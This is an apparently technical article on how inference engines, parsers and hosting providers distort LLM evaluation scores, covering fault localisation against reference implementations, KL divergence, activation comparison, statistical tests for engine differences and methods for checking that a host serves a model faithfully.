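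Wang and Sang distinguish masking from suppression. In masking, the model makes a call that the parser misses, so recovering it with a better parser corrects the measurement of the model. A constraint instead changes which call the model makes, and using one to suppress a bad call improves the system around the model.

### MiniMax M3 and the colours

Moustafa's image test from July 2026 gives a clearer contrast. Two hosts of MiniMax M3, Venice and Together, reported no image. The others, including MiniMax's own service, read a letter and a word correctly but got the colour wrong.

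Venice and Together had a fault of their own, since the model could see the images on other hosts. Moustafa attributes the colour mistake to the model because it happened on every host that passed on the image. That is the most likely explanation, but DeepSeek's faulty code is a reason for caution. If MiniMax had published image-processing code with a colour error and every host had copied it, the results would look the same. Checking the pixel values that reach the model would settle the question. The test used only three tiny images, so it doesn't show how often M3 gets colours wrong.

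Qwen3.5 122B mistook red for blue only on DeepInfra, which suggests the fault was in the engine rather than the model. An engine that swapped the red and blue channels would cause this mistake, but a swap wouldn't explain why the model also misread a letter on DeepInfra.

### Measuring the weights or the service

Whether these failures should count depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure what the weights can do or what a user receives. Both aims are defensible. Tang and Zheng make a similar distinction between comparing models under a fixed protocol and testing a model together with its server. The table shows what an evaluator would report for each aim.

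| Case | What the weights can do | What a user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 calls a tool that isn't offered | A model error, with a separate score for constrained decoding | No error on Moonshot's API, an error on a host without a constraint |
| Kimi K2 copies a badly formed old ID | A result only after correcting the history | Success or failure, depending on whether the host renames IDs |
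| MiniMax M3 gets a colour wrong | A model error, unless all hosts share a fault | An error |
| Venice or Together drops the image | No result, because the model never saw it | An error |
| The model recovers from a corrupted token | A result only from a repaired engine | A correct answer |
| V3.2-Exp with the faulty code | 59.6 on SWE-bench Verified, after the correction | 47.8 for as long as the host runs the old code |

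Both columns are valid, but they serve different purposes. A company choosing a host needs the second, because a score from a carefully repaired laboratory setup would mislead it. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works needs the first. A score is misleading when someone measures a service and publishes the result under the model's name.

A fixed protocol doesn't fully solve this, because it may suit one model better than another. According to Epoch AI, changing the agent program alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Adapting the program to each model brings out more of the model's ability, but it makes scores harder to compare, and the evaluator may end up tuning the program to the benchmark.

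### Safety evaluations that need an upper bound

Some safety evaluations estimate the most harm a model could do, for instance by helping someone break into computers. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should measure the weights, because an attacker can download them and ignore any host's restrictions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

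The attacker can also add software that helps the model. An evaluator looking for an upper bound should therefore test Kimi K2 with constrained decoding and corrected IDs, even though its calls to missing tools are the model's own mistakes. Anyone with the weights can make these fixes. For the same reason, the evaluator should also correct short token limits, lost reasoning and a poor agent program.

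According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, evaluators ran only some of their tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate of its ability rested on one benchmark, ExploitBench. CAISI gives K3's score on that benchmark as 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's. The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models they used for comparison, which is the right choice for measuring capability. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, so other people can now run it in setups that the evaluation didn't cover.

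No test result is strictly an upper bound on a model's ability. A score of 32% shows that the model can do at least that well in one setup, but most engine faults lower scores, so its true ability may be higher. An evaluator can remove the known faults, try several setups and allow a margin for any faults that remain. It is a mistake to treat a low score from an unchecked host as reassurance.

Faulty hosts may also make open models look further behind closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. According to the paper, part of the gap may come from the third-party hosts that evaluators use to keep their questions secret.

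Tests of safeguards need to cover the hosted service as well as the weights, since most people use a model through a host. Pape and colleagues tested the DeepSeek R1 Distill model with harmful prompts and found that the engine also affects the results. A model may be most capable in one setup and refuse least in another, so an evaluator who tests only one of them could miss the greater risk.

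## Locating a fault by comparison with a trusted implementation

A low score doesn't show which part of the engine caused it. Engineers narrow the search by comparing the suspect engine with a trusted one, usually Transformers. Developers compared the engine with another one for about half of the 70 resolved bugs that Gu and colleagues studied. For more than 60% of the bugs, they changed one configuration option at a time or reduced the failure to a small test.

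The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost.

| Check | Sign of a problem | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Read raw outputs and finish reasons | Answers cut off, or correct answers and tool calls not counted | Length limit, parser, scorer |
| Compare the prompt's token IDs | IDs differ from the reference's | Template, tokeniser, special tokens |
| Send a hand-built prompt, bypassing the chat endpoint | The failure disappears | The engine's handling of messages and tool calls |
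| Fix the sampling settings | The failure disappears | Sampling defaults and penalties |
| Repeat the same run | Results vary as much as between engines | Run-to-run variation |
| Switch off optimisations one at a time | The failure disappears | The optimisation in question |
| Compare next-token probabilities on a fixed text | Differences larger than rounding explains | Weights, model code and kernels, for similar texts |
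| Compare activations layer by layer | Differences stay large after one component | The components that match |

### Checks on inputs and outputs

An evaluator can rescore saved outputs without running the model again. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three extraction rules and got 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%, so the differences came entirely from the scorer. If many answers ended because they reached the length limit, the evaluator should raise the limit before investigating further.

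Next, the evaluator can check whether both engines gave the model the same input. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, vLLM returns the exact token IDs of the prompt and the answer if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true. The evaluator can compare these with the IDs that Transformers produces from the same messages. Comparing the text isn't enough, because the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way.

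Sending a hand-built prompt to the plain completion interface bypasses the engine's own use of the chat template. An engineer located Kimi K2's main problem in vLLM this way. The interface also returns the raw text without parsing tool calls, so if the failure disappears even though the token IDs already matched, the parser is the likely cause.

For the sampling check, AWS's *Debugging accuracy issues* recommends greedy decoding and the shortest prompt and output that still show the failure. The evaluator should also switch off any repetition penalty. A short prompt can hide faults that depend on length, such as the Gemma 3 attention bug. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* therefore recommends tests at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, with batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32.

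Repeating the run unchanged shows how much of the difference is noise. Verma's comparison of attention backends, for example, included such a rerun as a control.

### Switching off optimisations

Some faults appear only when an optimisation is on. One of NVIDIA's test scripts prompts a model to continue a sequence of numbers, adds the answer to the prompt and sends the result back, so that the second request reuses the KV cache. vLLM 0.13.0 passed the test. In vLLM 0.14.0, 2,047 of the second answer's 2,048 tokens had an invalid probability (NaN, "not a number"). NVIDIA traced the fault to prefix caching. A benchmark of unrelated single questions could easily miss it.

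A single option may turn off several features, which should then be tested separately. For example, vLLM's eager mode disables both CUDA graphs and a compiler that merges operations. In NVIDIA's test of a small DeepSeek R1 Distill model, 96 of 515 log-probabilities differed between normal and eager mode by more than the test's tolerance. The largest difference was 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5 in a token's probability. When NVIDIA disabled only the compiler and left CUDA graphs on, all the values agreed within the tolerance, so the compiler had caused the differences.

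NVIDIA describes such differences as normal, so they don't prove that the compiler has a bug. They are a likely explanation for a low score only if turning the compiler off also restores the score.

If occasional wrong tokens disappear when speculative decoding is turned off, it may be the cause. The same test works for alternative attention kernels. The evidence is stronger if the failure returns when the option is turned back on, because some faults come and go for other reasons. Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, depended on whether debugging tools were running.

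### Why the text has to be fixed

If the failure persists, the next step is to compare the engines' next-token probabilities. Comparing two freely generated answers doesn't work well, because once one token differs, the engines are continuing different texts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that outputs differed between two 16-bit formats for 30% to 64% of GSM8K prompts, and that the texts usually stayed different after they first diverged.

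A tester can give both engines the same text and compare their probabilities at every position, regardless of which token each engine would have chosen. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* explains that this method, called teacher forcing, keeps one early difference from affecting all later comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens then provides almost 1,000 comparisons, each with the same preceding tokens in both engines.

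The position of the first large difference helps locate the fault. If the first generated token is wrong, AWS recommends checking the loaded weights and the prefill stage, which processes the prompt. If the first token is right and later ones are wrong, the fault is probably in decoding, for example in the KV cache or the position numbers the engine assigns to new tokens.

When an engine reads the whole fixed text as a prompt, it uses only its prefill kernels, so this test can miss a decoding fault. NVIDIA has a script that generates a long answer, feeds the same tokens back as a prompt and compares the two sets of probabilities. Both sets come from the same engine, so the check needs no second implementation.

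NVIDIA also has a simple measure for comparing two engines. One engine generates the text, and both then give the log-probability of each token in it. The measure is the average of:

exp(|log-probability in engine A − log-probability in engine B|)

If one engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.40, the value for that token is 1.25. A perfect match gives 1.0, and NVIDIA investigates averages above 1.05. The measure can't detect good tokens that the generating engine never produces, so a stricter test repeats the comparison on text generated by the other engine.

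### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the possible next tokens instead of only the one in the text. If the reference gives token i the probability pᵢ and the engine under test gives it qᵢ, the divergence at that position is:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only three possible tokens:

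| Token | Reference p | Engine q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.1079 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0268 |

The order matters: swapping p and q gives 0.0291. Evaluators normally put the reference first and average the result over many positions.

llama.cpp has a built-in tool for this, described in llama.cpp's *Perplexity*. In the first run, the user gives the `perplexity` program the 16-bit model, a text and a file name after the option `--kl-divergence-base`, and the program saves the model's logits. In the second run, the user gives it the model under test and the same file, and adds `--kl-divergence`. The usual text is the test set of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The saved file takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3.

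The tool is mainly for measuring the effect of quantisation. The table shows llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B, including the average change in the probability of the token that came next in the text.

| Version | Mean KL divergence | Same top token (%) | Change in correct token's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0006 | – | +0.001 |
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.0014 | 97.7 | −0.019 |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.0055 | 96.0 | −0.007 |
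| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.0313 | 91.9 | −0.596 |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.4451 | 71.1 | −9.123 |

The 16-bit model doesn't score exactly 0 against itself, which the llama.cpp project attributes to rounding in the saved file. A separate CPU test comparing bf16 with FP16 gave only 0.000025. The noise floor depends on the setup, so it makes sense to measure it by running the reference against its own saved file.

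Storing only the most likely tokens saves a lot of space. For one Qwen3.6 model, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calculates about 485 KB per position for the full list and 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens. The formula then needs a minimum probability for tokens missing from the second model's list, because a zero would make the divergence infinite.

The calculation of KL divergence can also go wrong. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared quantised versions of a small Qwen model with the original and found that PyTorch's standard function was least reliable for the versions closest to the original. With 16-bit probabilities, about 38% of the values had been rounded to zero. Calculating directly from the logits gave the right result for every token. Such errors matter when looking for bugs because a subtle fault may cause only a small divergence.

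### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it makes the model better or worse. If token B in the three-token example is the correct one, the engine under test does better than the reference, but the divergence is still 0.0268. In the llama.cpp results, the 6-bit model's divergence was four times the 8-bit model's, yet its average loss of probability on the correct token was no larger.

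An average can also hide a fault that affects only a few positions. In tests that added noise to six models, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy held up as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. But if a bug causes a divergence of 0.5 at one position in every hundred and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.005. Those positions may matter most. When *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit model with its 16-bit original, many of the tokens with the highest divergence expressed hesitation or began a new line of reasoning. Checking the largest values as well as the mean makes such faults easier to find.

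The result also applies only to texts like the one tested. For example, vLLM's attention bug would cause no divergence on a text shorter than Gemma 3's sliding window. Because the test gives both implementations identical tokens and compares only their probabilities, it can't detect a broken template, an unsuitable repetition penalty or a faulty parser.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

A large divergence shows that the forward pass is wrong but not where. To find out, engineers record the activations, the arrays of numbers that each layer passes on, and look for the first layer where the two implementations disagree. Modular's *Layer comparison* gives this example from its own engine, MAX:

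| Component | Cosine similarity | Largest relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.000000 | 0 |
| Layer 0 | 1.000000 | 0.0000004 |
| Layer 1 | 0.999432 | 0.97 |
| Final normalisation | 0.998457 | 0.84 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrays point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Layer 1 used the wrong activation function, a formula applied to each number between two matrix multiplications, yet its similarity was still 0.9994. The drop from the previous layer's value reveals the fault more clearly than the value itself. The final normalisation also differs, but only because it received layer 1's wrong output.

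This test ran on a CPU and had almost no rounding error before the fault. In 16-bit calculations, even correct layers differ between implementations, so engineers need a control. llama.cpp recommends that developers adding a model to an existing family first check that the previous version passes the same comparison, because older models can have harmless mismatches.

Engineers can also compare an engine with its own earlier runs. SGLang runs a fixed prompt every night and compares the activations of selected layers with those from the previous successful run. SGLang's *Nightly Precision Regression Testing* acknowledges that small changes can add up unnoticed because every successful run becomes the new baseline. The test also can't find a fault that was already present in the first baseline.

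Comparing outputs on one input may not reveal a fault, even in a single kernel. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that faulty kernels can pass a comparison that uses one array size and few samples. Tests that included boundary sizes caught every faulty version in a set of 24 operations.

### How Ekka automates the comparison

Layer-by-layer comparison takes a lot of work when two engines organise the same model differently. Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, uses a language model to do most of this work. The user provides the model, some prompts and the settings for both engines, and Ekka runs the prompts and records every component's output.

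The first stage is component mapping, which finds the parts of the two programs that do the same job. Ekka condenses each model into an outline that lists repeated layers only once. The language model then matches the outlines piece by piece and can look up the code when a name is ambiguous. A separate check rejects components that don't exist and requires an explanation for any that remain unmatched.

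The second stage, activation alignment, makes the outputs comparable. For example, Transformers produces separate arrays for queries, keys and values, with widths of 1,024, 512 and 512, while vLLM produces a single array. The language model writes a short Python function that joins the three arrays and removes an extra dimension to match vLLM's output. This stage was the hardest part. When the model wrote the code in a single attempt, only about 7% of the components aligned correctly. Automatic checks, tools for matching arrays and a library of working examples raised this to about 88%.

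The third stage calculates the error ratio R for each pair of components. R is the tested engine's error divided by the reference's error at low precision, with both errors measured against the reference at full precision. Suppose the reference outputs (1.000, 2.000) at full precision and (1.003, 2.004) at low precision. Its low-precision error is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. An engine that outputs (1.004, 1.997) also has an error of 0.005, so R is 1, although the two low-precision outputs differ. An engine that outputs (1.030, 2.040) has an error of 0.050, so R is 10.

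Ekka flags ratios above 1.5 as suspicious, a threshold between the ratios of correct components and those of the known bugs. Because a wrong output can make the outputs of later components wrong too, Ekka looks for the earliest point where the ratio rises and stays high. A spike that disappears at the next component is more likely to be an alignment mistake.

Ekka found the faulty component in 80% of first attempts on 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang. With five attempts per bug, it found the component for 15 of the 17 bugs (88%). An attempt counted as successful if the faulty component was among three suspects, so an engineer might still have to check all three.

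Gu and colleagues also gave two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, the bug reports, the code and a script that reproduced each failure. The next table shows the agents' success rates on nine of the bugs, with two language models.

| System | Sonnet 4.5, one attempt (%) | Sonnet 4.5, five attempts (%) | Haiku 4.5, one attempt (%) | Haiku 4.5, five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
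| Ekka | 84 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60 | 66 | 31 | 66 |
| OpenCode | 48 | 66 | 27 | 55 |

Ekka with the weaker Haiku model did better than either agent with Sonnet, which suggests that the systematic comparison helped more than a stronger model did. Much better models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller today.

A diagnosis cost just under $30 on average in language-model fees. Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four. These bugs included Gemma 3's missing BOS token and a fault in SGLang that garbled the text in pictures from the image generator Qwen-Image. In the second case, the activations diverged after a normalisation step that used the wrong formula. One of the four, a kernel fault that affected Qwen 2, is also on the list of 17.

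### From a lower Llama 4 score to a faulty layer

Llama 4 lost accuracy in vLLM when the engine split the model over several GPUs. To locate such a fault, an engineer would first confirm that the answers were complete and that the token IDs matched the reference's, then change only the number of GPUs. If the score changed by more than it varied between repeated runs, the fault would probably be in code that depends on how the engine divides the model.

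Comparing activations then shows which component is at fault. Gu and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.49 at `q_norm`, the step that rescales the query vectors before attention, and traced it to normalisation over the wrong dimensions.

This kind of normalisation divides each number by the root mean square of its group. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention calculation. As a simplified example, suppose one head's query is (3, 3) and another's is (1, 1). Both become (1, 1) when normalised separately, but they become about (1.34, 1.34) and (0.45, 0.45) when normalised together. The first head then concentrates its attention too much, and the second spreads it too widely. The result also depends on which heads share a GPU, which would explain why the number of GPUs mattered.

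This is probably what happened, because one of vLLM's fixes for Llama 4 stopped the heads from sharing a normalisation. *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates*, from the accounting software company Digits, reports that the model's accuracy on the company's own benchmark rose from 46.4% to 51.9% after an update with this fix. The update contained several other changes, so the fix may account for only part of the gain. To confirm that a faulty layer caused a low score, an engineer has to correct that layer alone and rerun the benchmark.

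### What the method requires

Comparing activations requires the weights and control of the engine. Customers of a hosted model can read the outputs, fix the sampling settings, repeat a request and, with some hosts, get token probabilities. They can't inspect the layers or switch off the host's optimisations. With a closed model, only the company that runs it can do the full comparison.

The comparison also requires a correct reference. If both implementations contain the same mistake, as happened when engines copied DeepSeek's faulty V3.2-Exp code, their activations will agree and the ratio will stay near 1.

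Large models are expensive to compare. At 32-bit precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 4 TB of memory for its weights alone.

The recording tools have limits too. Ekka currently works only with engines based on PyTorch, which excludes llama.cpp, although llama.cpp has its own utility for logging intermediate values. Ekka also identifies the faulty component, but not the line of code. Another tool, msprobe, can record activations only in eager mode, according to vllm-metax's *msprobe Precision Debugging Guide*. A fault that occurs only with CUDA graphs would therefore not appear in its recordings.

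## Telling a real fault from statistical noise

Suppose a model scores 70% on GPQA Diamond in one engine and 64% in another. With only 198 questions, a gap of six points is weak evidence of a fault. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/198) ≈ 0.033

The standard error of each score is 3.3 points. Both scores vary, so if the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or about 4.6 points. Chance often produces differences of one standard error and occasionally two, so a gap of nine points would be borderline.

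### Comparing the same questions in pairs

When two engines run the same model on the same questions, their scores are correlated, because both usually solve the easy questions and fail the hardest ones. The difference between their scores depends only on the flips, which are the questions that one engine gets right and the other gets wrong. If a share f of the n questions flips and the engines are equally good, the standard error of the difference is √(f/n). With flips on 10% of GPQA Diamond's questions, it is 2.2 points, compared with 4.6 if the scores were treated as independent.

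McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the flips. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the engines are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The table shows two invented examples, each with 60 flips among 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the engines are equally good.

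| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score (points) | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 6.67 | about 0.01 |
| 33 | 27 | −0.5 | 0.60 | about 0.44 |

The first result is good evidence of a real loss, and the second could easily be chance. An unpaired comparison would have missed the first one because, for a model that scores about 80%, the unpaired standard error is 1.6 points, slightly more than the loss itself.

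The same test rules out chance as the reason for the DeepSeek R1 Distill model's low GSM8K score in Ollama. The model gave 219 fewer correct answers in Ollama than in Transformers, and about 361 answers differed between the two, so the statistic is at least 219²/361 ≈ 133.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version that tests only for losses. It computes the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least b times in b + c tosses. For at least 40 heads in 60 tosses, that probability is 0.7%.

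One significance test was tried on Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Some runs tested changes that should not affect quality: repeating the run, switching to Transformers, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, but the test detected no significant loss. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits, however, lowered the score by 0.79 points (p < 0.0001).

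The number of flips alone is a poor sign of damage. An 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of the scores without reducing measured quality, while the 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and did reduce it.

Evaluators who test many engine versions can save time by leaving out questions that hardly ever flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. The score never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included about 89% of the flips that the 8-bit cache caused.

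### Repeated answers at a temperature above zero

At a temperature above 0, a model's answers vary between runs even if nothing else changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard maths and programming problems. The runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them. A single answer per question would be a poor basis for comparing engines on such problems.

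A better method is to collect several answers per question from each engine, average their scores for each question, and subtract one engine's average from the other's. This gives one difference per question. If these differences have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√n, where n is the number of questions, not the number of answers.

Counting answers instead of questions makes a score look too precise. With ten answers to each of 198 questions, counting all 1,980 answers gives a standard error of about 1 point for a score of 70%. But if the model always gives the same answer to a given question, the nine repeats add no information and the standard error is 3.3 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

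Running a benchmark more times reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the answers, but not the uncertainty from having few questions. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times. This helps a lot in comparing two engines on the same 198 questions, but less in estimating how the model would do on other science questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated answers, but advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variation.

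Kaplan also recommends comparing the reference with itself first. In his study, another language model rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings of two runs of the same model differed by 0.05, well within the noise. He then added a form of speculative decoding that should leave the model's probabilities unchanged apart from rounding, so any clear difference had to come from his own software. This check exposed two bugs during development.

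### Many comparisons at once

If an evaluator runs 20 independent comparisons between equally good engines, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing every combination of engine, model and benchmark quickly makes false alarms likely.

The Holm correction keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

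*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 33 comparisons between vLLM and Transformers, using three small models on 11 measures each. With greedy decoding, 10 of the differences were significant, all for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The paper attributes them to vLLM's kernels. But ordinary rounding would rarely shift 10 of the 11 measures so clearly, so a difference in the prompt or settings is also worth checking.

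Evaluators can also combine benchmarks into one test. Pooling all the flips works best when a fault lowers every score a little, but it can hide a fault that affects only one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the largest drop on any single benchmark, correcting for the fact that it was chosen as the largest. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the p-value for the largest drop was 0.014.

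### Showing that an engine is good enough

A p-value of 0.44 does not show that two engines are equally good. In the invented example with 33 and 27 flips, the estimated loss is 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.59. The 90% confidence interval (1.645 standard errors either way) runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.4, so the result is compatible with no loss but also with a loss of more than one point.

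An equivalence test reverses the question. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. With an estimated difference d and standard error SE, the engines pass if both of these are true:

d + 1.645 × SE < m

d − 1.645 × SE > −m

The whole 90% interval then lies within the margin. The engines in the example would pass with a two-point margin but not with a one-point margin. An evaluator who cares only about losses needs to check only the loss side of the interval.

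The number of questions this takes depends on how many scores flip. To rule out a loss of m with a 5% risk of error, and to have an 80% chance of passing an engine that has no loss, the evaluator needs about:

n = f × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

The table applies this formula to flip rates from Kübler and colleagues and from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which collects 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals.

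| Comparison | Scores that flip (%) | Questions to exclude a 2-point loss | Questions to exclude a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM repeated, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 200 | 800 |
| vLLM and Transformers, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 430 | 1,700 |
| Compressed and original models, GSM8K | 7.7 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Compressed and original models, all benchmarks | 12.0 | 1,900 | 7,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. GSM8K's 1,319 questions are therefore too few to exclude a one-point loss in three of the four cases, and GPQA Diamond's 198 are too few in all of them. The required question counts are also minimums, because excluding a one-point loss takes four times as many questions if the engine really loses half a point.

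Singh uses the same formula for tests that must rule out both a loss and a gain. But an 80% chance of ruling out both requires 1.282 in place of 0.842, which means about 39% more questions.

Few developers do any of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none of them came with an acceptable margin of difference set in advance. Identical accuracy doesn't show that two models perform the same on each question, either. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those some individual scores had flipped between right and wrong.

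### Rare faults

Even a large benchmark can miss a fault that ruins one answer in 1,000. Such a fault lowers the score of a model that would otherwise get 90% by only 0.09 points. If harmless rounding also flips 3% of the answers between right and wrong, a paired test would need more than 200,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting the loss. Noise of this kind is part of the reason Anthropic's evaluations missed its faults in 2025.

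Counting the symptom directly is far more efficient. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 answers. More generally, if none of n answers shows a symptom, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Zhipu's cache fault affected 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests, so detecting it reliably would have required about 6,000 to 10,000 requests under similar load.

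The table lists some symptoms that a program can count without knowing the right answers.

| What to count | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Answers that hit the length limit or stop early | A low output cap, endless repetition or a fault at the host |
| Garbled or repeated text late in long outputs | An error in the attention window or KV cache |
| Characters from a script that doesn't belong in the answer | Corrupted probabilities or a sampling fault |
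| Tool calls that break their schema or name a missing tool | A template or parser error, or a model mistake |
| Empty replies with a success code | A parser error or a lost answer |

The reference engine's answers need the same counts, because models sometimes repeat themselves or write bad tool calls even when the engine works correctly. Suppose 8 of 2,000 answers from the suspect engine contain stray characters and none of 2,000 from the reference do. If both engines had the same underlying rate, the chance that all eight would come from the suspect engine is 1 in 256. Even if all eight answers were wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, which is about one standard error if the two engines' scores differ on 3% of the questions.

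Long outputs are worth testing separately because each token is another chance for a fault to appear. A fault that affects one token in 10,000 would rarely show up in short multiple-choice answers, but it would appear in about 63% of answers that are 10,000 tokens long.

### Comparing a host's text with a reference

Customers of a hosted model can test whether its output follows the same probabilities as a trusted copy's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a reference, then measures how similar the answers are. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. The statistic for each prompt is:

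average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets of answers come from the same probabilities, the statistic's expected value is 0. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches a host answer at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original. This is a permutation test, and the statistic is a form of maximum mean discrepancy.

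Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, with ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected quantisation or watermarking (a hidden pattern in the choice of words) with a median probability of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to hosted Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and it flagged 11 of 31 as different from Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce only one or two such results among 31.

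A rejection shows that the output differs, but not that it is worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of closed models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample and doesn't certify that the reseller is serving the model faithfully.

### Using log-probabilities

When a host returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, they provide much more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so the method averages them over ten requests and applies a permutation test to the difference from an earlier set of requests.

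They compared the methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They measured AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

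The main obstacle to using this test is that only 23% of the models accessible through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The test also covers little of the engine, because a one-token prompt with a one-token answer can't reveal faults in long-context handling, the parser or KV cache reuse during generation.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids log-probabilities by searching for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely. A small change in the model then visibly changes how often each token appears. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the best alternatives that use only text. However, harmless rounding differences also shift how often each token appears, so an alarm may only mean that the host has changed its hardware.

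### Sharing a random seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make a stricter comparison by removing most of the randomness from sampling. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the tester knows the seed that generates the random numbers, a trusted engine can reproduce them. The tester feeds it the host's text and calculates, at every position:

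gap = (zᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (zₕ + T × gₕ)

Here z is a logit from the trusted engine, g is the random number and T is the temperature. The subscript v marks the token the trusted engine would choose, and h marks the token the host chose. The gap is 0 if they are the same token. It is tiny if rounding has swapped two nearly tied tokens, and larger if a setting is wrong or the weights are damaged. The tester caps extreme values and then averages the gaps.

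When a host runs the model faithfully, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues measured AUC only over false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Their method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache.

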